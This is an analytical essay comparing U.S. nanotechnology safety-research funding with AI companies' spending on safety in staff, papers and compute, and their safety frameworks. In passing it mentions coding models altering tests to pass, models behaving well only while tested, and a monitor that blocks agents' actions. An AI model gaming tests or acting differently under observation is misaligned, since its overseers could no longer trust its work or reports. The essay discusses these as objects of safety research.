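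The physicist Andrew Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, explained why these new properties could be dangerous. Very small particles can get inside cells, and some may pass from the lungs into the blood. In one experiment, rats died within half an hour of exposure to nanosized particles, at a dose that would have seemed safe for larger particles. Nobody planned to sell those particles, and the researchers found the effect by accident. Maynard was worried about ordinary dust and creams, and dismissed as science fiction the idea of "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that might take over the world. Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy money* (2006) describes how he opened a jar of powder in front of an audience, let a puff escape, asked whether it was safe to breathe and said that nobody knew.

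### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The Clinton administration launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 to speed up research and help companies turn it into products. The initiative has no research money of its own. Its budget is the sum of what the participating agencies choose to spend, so it cannot move money from a microchip project to a toxicity study. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit for Congress, reports that the initiative's working group on health and environmental risks, set up in 2003, also had no power over spending.

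Since fiscal year 2005, the agencies have reported their research on environmental, health and safety risks separately. This budget line covers projects whose main purpose is to understand or deal with nanotechnology's risks to health or the environment. For example, researchers might measure how many particles workers inhale or trace where particles go in soil and water. The definition does not mention deliberate misuse.

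In 2006 the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research in every field, provided 56% of the money. The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), whose job is to protect people from such risks, together provided only a fifth.

| Fiscal year | Reported safety research | Share of federal nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
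| 2005 | $35m | 3% |
| 2006 | $38m | 3% |
| 2010 | $90m | 5% |
| 2012 (proposed) | $124m | 6% |
| 2024 | $54m | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49m | 2.3% |
| 2026 (proposed) | $15.5m | 1.1% |

The last three rows come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026) and are not strictly comparable with the others. The budget category was still called "Environment, Health, and Safety" in the 2018 supplement, according to JD Supra's *NNI Publishes Supplement to President’s 2018 Budget Request*. It is now called "Responsible Development" and also covers ethical and social questions. Since the new category is wider, safety research has probably fallen more since 2010 than the table shows.

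The 2026 proposal would cut total nanotechnology research funding by 32% from the year before and this line by 68%. NIOSH, which spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, all of it on this line, would get nothing. Congress makes the final decision, so these figures are what the administration requested, not what the agencies spent.

### Maynard's count and the GAO audit

Officials at first estimated that the government was spending about $100 million a year on research into the risks of nanotechnology. Critics objected that much of this research had no obvious connection with risk, and in 2005 the officials lowered the figure to $38.5 million for the coming year. They did not publish a list of the projects it covered.

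Maynard, the chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a think-tank programme in Washington, tried to check the number. He had earlier helped to lead the government's working group on risks. His project collected descriptions of government-funded research and sorted them by relevance. It called a study "highly relevant" only if it was specifically about the health or environmental risks of engineered nanomaterials. Studies of welding fumes, or of new applications that might also reveal something about safety, counted only as relevant.

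Maynard found $30.6 million of research with any relevance in 2005, of which $10.8 million, about 1% of federal nanotechnology research, was highly relevant. The largest gap was at the National Science Foundation, which reported $24 million where he found $2.5 million of highly relevant work. His inventory was incomplete, because some agencies did not cooperate, and it covered a slightly different twelve months. He did not think these problems could explain a gap of almost $28 million.

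Senators then asked GAO to investigate. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI* quotes their complaint about "a lack of transparency". GAO's auditors had better data than Maynard, because the five agencies that provided 96% of the money gave them data on every project. They read abstracts and grant applications for all 119 projects from 2006, asked whether the main purpose of each was to study risk, and discussed doubtful cases with the agencies.

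GAO concluded that 22 of the projects, worth $6.5 million of the $37 million reported, did not mainly study whether nanomaterials are harmful. Many aimed instead to use nanotechnology to clean up polluted soil or filter water, and two at NIOSH aimed to use it to protect workers, for example by detecting toxic gases.

The auditors did not accuse anyone of deception. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for research that improved the environment. Officials dropped it when they redesigned the categories, and managers put the projects they had already started in the closest remaining category. The official figure also left out some safety research. The Food and Drug Administration had paid for 15 studies of possible health risks from its general funds, and nobody counted them because the agency did not have a research budget.

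GAO was left with $30.5 million, almost the same as Maynard's total for research of any relevance. The match is a coincidence, since the two figures cover different years and are based on different tests. The audit supports Maynard's complaint that the official figure was too high, but not his conclusion that most of it was wrongly counted.

In 2008 the government published a research strategy that listed 246 projects and put safety research in 2006 at $68 million. In his testimony on *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard told Congress that only 62 of them were highly relevant. The list even included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which received about $28.6 million a year, though the $68 million can't have included every listed project in full. By then there were at least five answers to the question of how much the government had spent in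 a single year:

| What was counted for 2006 | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant projects on the government's list (Maynard) | $13m | 1% |
| Highly relevant projects in a wider search (Maynard) | $20m | 2% |
| Projects mainly about risk at five agencies (GAO) | $30.5m | 2% |
| The official safety line | $38m | 3% |
| The 2008 research strategy | $68m | 5% |

Maynard's own categories were not perfect. In 2008 he counted research on nanoparticles from any source, a looser test than he had used two years earlier. A $948,000 asthma programme run by universities in Texas and New Mexico made up 7% of the $13 million he classed as "highly relevant". In the wider search, he found $37.8 million of research that was either highly or "substantially" relevant, which is almost the same as the official total. The second category included work on applications that had a clear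 bearing on risk.

A small change in the definition was enough to double or halve the disputed total, without anyone inventing a number. Counts of AI safety papers or computing power have the same problem. Labeling did not improve much over time. When GAO looked again in 2012, reported spending had more than doubled, but 18% of the projects it reviewed from 2010 were still not clearly about risk.

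### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, thought the lack of a plan was a bigger problem than the size of the budget. In a review published in 2009, its committee, which included Maynard, found that the government's 2008 strategy was not really a strategy, because it had no clear goals, no plan for reaching them and no way to measure progress. The committee also thought the government might be overstating how much its existing projects would reveal about risk.

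Maynard had already found signs of poor planning. In 2006 he identified 24 projects on how nanomaterials affect the lungs and none on how they affect the gut, although people were eating some of these materials. He also complained that about 80% of the safety money he could link to a type of material went to carbon, which was in only 34% of the products on his list. He suspected that researchers were studying what they already knew how to study.

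A second committee proposed its own research plan in 2012. It wanted the government to keep spending about $120 million a year and to add a modest amount for shared data, better instruments and standard samples. The committee also wanted to separate the initiative's two jobs, promoting nanotechnology and managing research on its risks. Combining them was a mild form of the dual mandate that had caused so much trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2013 the committee reported mixed scientific progress and repeated that somebody needed authority over the safety budget.

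Outside reviewers have since turned to other subjects. The National Science and Technology Council lists six main recommendations from the National Academies' latest review of the initiative, published in 2025, and all six are about laboratories and equipment.

### What is known about harm

Carbon nanotubes, tiny rolled-up sheets of carbon, have given the most reason for concern. In 2008 an Edinburgh-led team that included Maynard injected several kinds into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused the same kind of inflammation and scarring as asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one stiff type as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but it did not have enough evidence to classify the others.

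NIOSH used such research to recommend workplace exposure limits. In 2011 it recommended a limit for very fine titanium dioxide, a white pigment, that was one-eighth of the limit for larger particles. In 2013 it recommended a maximum of one microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre of air.

There is little evidence that nanomaterials have harmed people. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women with severe lung damage, two of whom died, who had worked in a badly ventilated room where a spray process released nanoparticles. Other specialists doubted that nanoparticles were the cause, because nobody had measured the women's exposure and they had also breathed in other chemicals. In 2006 a company recalled a German spray called Magic Nano after users had trouble breathing, but the spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles. The largest known effect of nanomaterials on public health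 is beneficial, as the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines in the United States deliver their genetic instructions in tiny particles of fat.

This record is reassuring about most nanomaterials but less so about stiff nanotubes. The cancers that asbestos causes usually appear decades after exposure, and few people worked with nanotubes before the 2000s.

These findings also suggest that Maynard's criticism of the priorities was only partly right. The emphasis on carbon and the lungs turned out to be sensible, but the gut deserved attention too. In 2021 the European Union's food safety agency decided that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as a food colouring, because some of the particles are nanosized and the agency could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned the colouring in food the next year, while the United States still allows it.

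### Was the share too low?

Maynard asked in 2006 for $100 million of highly relevant research over two years, which meant about $40 million a year more than the government was spending. We can compare this with the cost of asbestos. According to the Rand Corporation, American companies and their insurers had paid about $70 billion in asbestos claims by the end of 2002. The extra $80 million would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of a similar bill by

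$80 million ÷ $70 billion = 0.11%,

or about one in 900. If the likely damage was only a tenth as large, because companies used far less of the material and regulators were more alert, the research would have needed to lower the chance by about one in 90.

One in 900 seems a modest requirement when nobody had tested whether long nanotubes behaved like asbestos, and even one in 90 is not absurd. A cheap experiment answered that question and showed manufacturers which shapes to avoid. The government was therefore probably spending too little on the right research in 2006. The case that it was still spending too little in 2010, when it reported $90 million, is much weaker. Nothing learned since suggests that a larger budget would have prevented serious harm, and better planning would probably have achieved more than extra money.

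In 2008, Maynard went further and asked for at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research funding to go to safety, but Congress never made this minimum law. He had based his earlier request for $50 million a year on a list of urgent questions, but he gave no similar calculation for the 10%.

### The Human Genome Project's fixed share

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all human DNA, guaranteed a share of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. In 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the NIH and had earlier voted against the Asilomar statement, announced that the share would be about 3%. The NIH later raised it to 5%, and Congress made that the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which paid for part of the project, set aside about 3%.

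The money paid for research on subjects such as genetic privacy and whether insurers would refuse customers with risky genes. A fixed share of the budget protected this work from yearly arguments over funding and created a field of study that had hardly existed before.

Critics complained that the field had little influence. Most of the money went to academics who proposed their own topics, and nobody had the job of turning their findings into policy. A congressional committee made this criticism in 1992 and called for an independent body to advise on genetic policy. In 1996 Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's advisory group, resigned after disputes with NIH officials over its independence and resources.

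The programme's supporters can point to the 2008 law that bars American health insurers and employers from genetic discrimination, because the advisory group helped draft early recommendations on the subject. But the law passed thirteen years later, after a long campaign by patients' groups and others, so it is hard to say how much credit the programme deserves.

Nobody set a share of nanotechnology funding for safety research in advance, and officials added up the share afterwards. A fixed 10% would have produced more safety research, but it would also have given every agency a reason to count other projects towards it. Agencies mislabelled projects even without a quota, and some of those GAO found were in the safety category only because they fit no other.

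### The four questions

The government spent between 1% and 5% of its nanotechnology research money on safety in 2006, depending on what counts as safety research, and more by 2010. These figures leave out what companies spent on testing their own products, which nobody has counted reliably.

The initiative's safety work had more funding than authority. The working group could suggest priorities but could not fund them. Only regulators could keep a product off the market, and in 2006 they had few tests designed for nanomaterials. NIOSH's exposure limit for nanotubes is only a recommendation.

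Safety research on nanotechnology began before any illness was confirmed, which is a better record than that of asbestos or most industrial chemicals. But it began after products were already on sale. Maynard's project had found about 300 consumer goods on the market by mid-2006, two years before the government published a research strategy.

The research identified a dangerous type of nanotube while few people were working with it, and it gave employers limits to follow. If the government neglected safety, it did so mainly in the first few years and on a small scale. The 2026 proposal would end NIOSH's nanotechnology research before an asbestos-like disease would normally appear in the people who have worked with nanotubes longest.

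## People, papers and computing power that AI companies give to safety

AI companies do not report safety spending as a separate line, as the American nanotechnology budget does, so outsiders have mainly counted the people who work on safety and the papers they write. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, goes to safety. As with nanotechnology, the share devoted to safety depends on what is counted as safety, and just as much on the total used for comparison.

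### People

The leading AI companies have "just a few hundred people" working on safety, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). The column relies on a rough estimate of the companies' staffing. Second-hand reports put the number at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or 3.4% at most. Those exact figures are unconfirmed, and the estimate is too rough to be accurate to the last digit.

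Total staff is also a poor basis for comparison, because many employees of an AI company do not build models. If a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, hires another 1,000 people to sell its product, its safety share falls from 5% to 2.5% even though the safety team is the same size. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the jobs advertised in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up only 12% and 7%. The paper did not count safety jobs separately, and the mix of advertised jobs may differ from the mix of current staff.

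These totals also go out of date quickly. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus.

The 2025 count of 1,100 people that Qureshi cites includes staff at charities, university groups and government institutes as well as companies. About 600 worked on technical safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one person). The person who compiled the count estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. He found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

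His technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The total of 90 at these companies is far below Olson's few hundred. Growth over the following months may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from different definitions of a safety worker. A columnist may include engineers who build filters against misuse, whom somebody counting alignment researchers may class as product engineers.

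An academic who read the 2025 count thought it badly underestimated the field because it covered only self-described AI safety organisations, which left out many university researchers. He also suggested looking at Chinese institutes. Another reader, who worked at a Cambridge research centre listed as having 25 people, guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The policy list included OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, which also has policy staff. The technical list includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

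The academic accepted that some employees of the listed organisations do not work on safety, but he expected omissions to affect the total more, which seems right. The field has clearly grown since 2022, but the fivefold rise in policy staff may be partly due to a more thorough search.

### Papers

Publications are easier to count because conferences list them. Of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), 2,328 (4.2%) were classified as AI safety. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four groups: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

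| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2023 count is close to the 1–3% that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited that year, but if the classifier is even roughly accurate, their figure is now out of date.

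The growth is uneven. Almost half the papers cover either interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model (657), or training models to behave as intended (457). The next largest subjects are resistance to adversarial inputs (298), red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave (286), and safeguards (199). Only 34 papers cover models that scheme or deceive, nine cover control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its developers, and three cover biological risks. Researchers may be choosing familiar subjects, as Maynard suspected in nanotechnology. But the count leaves out reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so the subjects with few papers may be less neglected than they look.

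The people who built the classifier also describe its boundary between safety and other research as fuzzy. Under their scheme, a paper on stopping a model from inventing facts counts as truthfulness research, though a hospital that relied on the model would call it safety. Counting such papers as safety would raise the safety share in every year and could change the trend.

The larger problem with judging companies by these papers is that most were written elsewhere. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the total, since some papers may have authors from more than one of these companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 that could be checked did. The rise in the share therefore shows mainly that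 researchers outside the established safety groups have taken up the subject.

Another study collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used Google's Gemini model to classify each as safety work or not, based on its title. The estimated share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023.

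That conclusion is weak. As a reader pointed out, Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment website, which the study had not searched. Google DeepMind's index also includes much scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Another reader made the more basic objection that none of these companies publishes most of the research that makes its best models more capable. A company can therefore raise the safety share of its publications just by keeping more of its other work secret.

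### Anthropic's figure for compute

A company's own records can avoid this problem because they include the work it keeps secret. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that developers report how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI systems, and how well people oversee those systems.

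During the week of 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety. For AI-driven R&D, which presumably means research that Claude carries out with little human direction, about 12% of the compute went to safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* both report the figures this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead says the 12% was AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute.

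The two safety shares also imply that AI-driven research probably used half of the R&D compute or less, allowing for rounding. If it had used more, its 12% safety share would have brought the overall share above 6%, even if the company had done no other safety work.

The meaning of the 6% depends on how broadly Anthropic defined safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the compute as going to "safety monitoring", while Business Today refers to safety work in general. The difference could be large. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working inside the company at a time, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000. If the safety share includes this monitoring, it will tend to rise as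 the company runs more agents, even if nobody does more safety research.

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, which suggests that it left out doubtful cases. It also says that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A researcher can spend a month thinking about how a model might deceive its testers and use almost no compute, while one large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Safety's share of compute may therefore understate its share of effort.

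A single week is a small sample. If a company starts a large training run that raises its R&D compute by half, while its safety work continues as before, the share going to safety drops from 6% to 4% until the run ends. A company that can choose which week to publish could also pick one that makes it look good, although there is no sign that Anthropic did so.

Comparing companies would need a shared method, because without common definitions one developer's 4% could represent more safety work than another's 6%. Anthropic says no such method exists, and it wants other developers to publish similar measurements regularly. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its compute at the time to safety research is not a comparable figure, because it was a promise about future use and covered a different total.

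Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic method. Each company would log all its compute use in chip-hours, recording the user, the model and the type of work. It would then publish separate totals for capabilities research and other research. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, which would involve much larger shifts in compute. Safety work uses less compute and is less clearly defined, so it would be harder to measure this way.

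### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has produced the most detailed financial figures about the company, but the Indian Express reported in September 2026 that a draft of the prospectus did not disclose spending on safety research. According to the draft, the returns on investment in safety were unclear, and safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages covered risks and 48 covered the business itself, though companies write long risk sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

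Anthropic made a version of its S-1, the filing for its IPO, public on 26 October and added most of the missing financial figures a week later, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, used the October version to estimate how the company divided its computing power.

| Compute costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
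|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free use of Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

We can combine the last figure with the 6% from July to get a rough idea of the money involved:

0.06 × $5.93 billion = $0.36 billion.

This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures cover different periods and activities. The 6% comes from a week in July, after the half-year covered by the $5.93 billion. It also covers only AI R&D, while the $5.93 billion includes any other use the company makes of Claude, such as drafting contracts or answering employees' questions. If a fifth of the money went on such uses, the safety figure would fall to $0.28 billion. The $5.93 billion is also a lower estimate, which Tom's Hardware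 reached by subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free use could have cost. A share of compute may not equal the same share of spending, since some chips cost more to run than others.

The percentage again depends on which total is used. The same $0.36 billion would be 6% of the estimated R&D compute, 4% of all Anthropic's compute and 2.2% of its $16.3 billion revenue for the half-year. None of these is close to the third of AI research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want for safety and ethical use. But the $0.36 billion excludes salaries, and safety research may depend unusually heavily on people.

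Anthropic also wrote its two publications for different audiences. In a post about slowing down AI development, a high safety figure makes the company look responsible. Prospective shareholders may see the same spending as money that could have gone into a better product. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the draft prospectus. If he is right, the lack of a figure there does not mean that the company spends little on safety. American accounting rules require companies to report total R&D costs, but not how much of them went to safety.

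### Work that serves both purposes

Much of the work in these counts makes products better as well as safer. For example, stopping a coding model from altering tests to pass them, instead of fixing the program, removes a worrying form of misbehaviour and makes the product easier to sell. Interpretability might one day expose a hidden aim in a model, but it could also help engineers find out why the model makes mistakes in long calculations. Training for intended behaviour, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards are four of the largest subfields in the conference papers. Together they make up 53% of the safety papers, and a developer has commercial reasons to pay for all four.

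Whether to count such work depends on the question. It belongs in a measure of how well a company protects the public, because a safeguard protects people whatever the motive for building it. But a measure of what the company gives up for safety should leave out anything it would have done anyway for profit.

The amount a company gives up for safety can differ greatly from the amount it spends on work that protects people. A company might label $6 million of a $100 million research budget as safety. If $4 million of that would have paid for itself through better products, the company is giving up only $2 million for safety. But if another $10 million, labelled as capabilities, made the model more reliable in ways that prevent accidents, then $16 million helped to protect people. The company could accurately report its safety share as 2%, 6% or 16%, depending on what it counts.

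The figures for software and nanotechnology had similar problems, but the overlap between safety work and product work is probably greater in AI, because a model that does what people intend is both the product and a large part of what safety researchers want. The Amodeis' argument about customers applies to this shared work, but much less to work on dangers that customers would not notice, such as a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. Counting the people who work on such hidden dangers separately would be more informative than any of the totals.

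Some critics think the size of the effort doesn't matter. One reader of the study of company publications argued that none of the companies' safety work could prevent an AI from killing everyone, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because the companies would be easier to shut down. The evidence doesn't support claims this strong, since nobody knows which methods will work on much more capable models. But more papers or chips do not necessarily reduce the danger.

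### A rising share and a widening gap

Safety can receive a growing share of resources while the absolute gap between it and other work widens. From 2019 to 2025, safety's share of the papers accepted at the three conferences rose from 0.3% to 6.1%. Over the same period, the gap between the number of papers on other subjects and the number on safety grew from 2,683 to 10,761.

The gap in spending can also widen while safety's share rises. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, from $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion per half-year. If, as a hypothetical example, the safety share had doubled from 3% to 6%, spending on safety compute would have grown about tenfold, from $36 million to $356 million. The gap between safety and all other compute spending would still have grown from $1.1 billion to $5.2 billion.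 To keep the gap from widening, the company would have had to raise the safety share to about 40%.

That 40% should not be treated as a target. Safety spending doesn't need to match capabilities spending, and some safety results can be reused. One experiment with mice showed nanotube makers which shapes to avoid, and the result applied however many tonnes they produced. A good method for detecting deception might also work on several generations of models. Other safety work has to grow with the technology, because each new ability may need new tests and 30,000 agents need more monitoring than 300.

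The most important gap is between what AI systems can do and what their developers can reliably check, and no budget measures it directly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers track whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight keeps pace. They argue that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not capture these effects.

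Automation could upset the balance between safety and capabilities research even if spending shares stayed the same. An AI agent can try hundreds of changes to a model and keep those that raise a test score. It is harder to automate a search for faults that nobody has thought of or that the model may be hiding. Suppose agents made capabilities research three times as productive and safety research only one and a half times as productive. A developer that gave 6% of its effort to safety would have to give about 11% to keep the same ratio of safety results to capabilities results. Anthropic's 12% safety share for AI-driven research would be about enough in this invented case. If agents helped safety research more than capabilities research, 6% would be more than enough.

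### The first of the four questions

Resources for AI safety have grown quickly, at least in people and papers, and safety's share is below 10% in most of the available figures. Anthropic's 6% comes closest to a direct figure for a company, but it covers only one week and Anthropic measured it itself. None of these percentages measures what another dollar, chip or researcher would have achieved.

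Anthropic gave more useful evidence in its draft prospectus, where it said that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and staff. This means that the company turns down some safety work to build better models, or builds them more slowly to do the safety work. A list of the safety projects that Anthropic has delayed or rejected, with their costs, would reveal much more about neglect than another percentage. The company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and monitor such figures. They could check the 6% project by project, as GAO checked the nanotechnology budget.

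## Safety rules and promises at AI companies

Money and chips for safety research help only if somebody can act on the results when a product is due for release. Most of the leading AI companies have published a safety framework, which contains rules for what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. The companies wrote these rules themselves, and at first nobody outside the companies could enforce them.

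### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The rule on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the usual four parts:

1. **Threshold.** The company names a capability that would call for more protection. Here it is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons.
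2. **Test.** Staff check whether a new model has reached the threshold.
3. **Safeguard.** If it has, the company must protect it better. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and guards against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. **Decision.** Somebody judges whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide together.

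Testing is the weakest part. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the policy that passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

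A few thresholds are fairly precise. OpenAI has one for a model that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Most thresholds are vaguer and use terms like "meaningful uplift" without a definition of how much uplift is meaningful.

No company has said how likely a disaster would have to be before it stopped. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm is acceptable. Engineers redesigned nuclear weapons because of Carl Walske's one-in-a-million limits, even though nobody could verify from experience that the weapons met them. A probability limit for AI would be at least as hard to verify, but outsiders could see if the company later raised it.

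### Three outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts reviewed this evidence, and each graded the areas closest to their expertise. They could weight the indicators as they liked.

Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, just short of a B−. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The table shows no grade above a D+ in that area, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as C−.

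The institute campaigns on AI risk. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The 37 indicators include endorsing that statement and answering the institute's survey, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the people who run the index. These two indicators can't explain most of the low grades, because both are in the information-sharing area, where the leading companies did best.

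The second assessment compares companies' written rules with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting measures that other companies already use.

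Risk culture was among the weaker areas. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on how the company makes attention to risk part of ordinary work. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on letting staff report problems, partly because employees can do so anonymously. OpenAI scored 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

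Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises, but companies may do more or less than they promise. xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on it. A company with less capable models can easily make ambitious promises, because it may never have to keep them. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third.

The third assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked at what companies had done about earlier promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and research. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them scored each company separately, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the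 rest with their colleagues. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. On average, companies met 53%.

Only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. They had included safety assessments in their pre-launch process and given the teams tools to block people who misused their products. OpenAI and Anthropic did not receive it, although they scored higher overall.

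The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure fits its other numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest scores, with two indicators each, so Amazon and Google can have met only one each. In total, the companies met 8 indicators out of a possible 48, or 17%.

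This is weak evidence of poor security, because the companies had not promised to publish their defences, and doing so might help a thief. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models at all. A high score can mean equally little. Fourteen companies got the top score for marking AI-made pictures and sound, many of them because they had no products that made either.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
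|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | 83% |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the first two) | C | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | 67% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | F | 16% | Did not sign |

All three put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but the first two are not fully independent of each other, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. The scores depend mostly on the standard used. OpenAI can score 83% against a loosely worded promise and 33% against the practice of a mature industry.

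### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He added that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

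Later that month *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The article cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Some of these people may have had grievances, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. But their accounts agree, and OpenAI does not seem to have published figures that contradict them.

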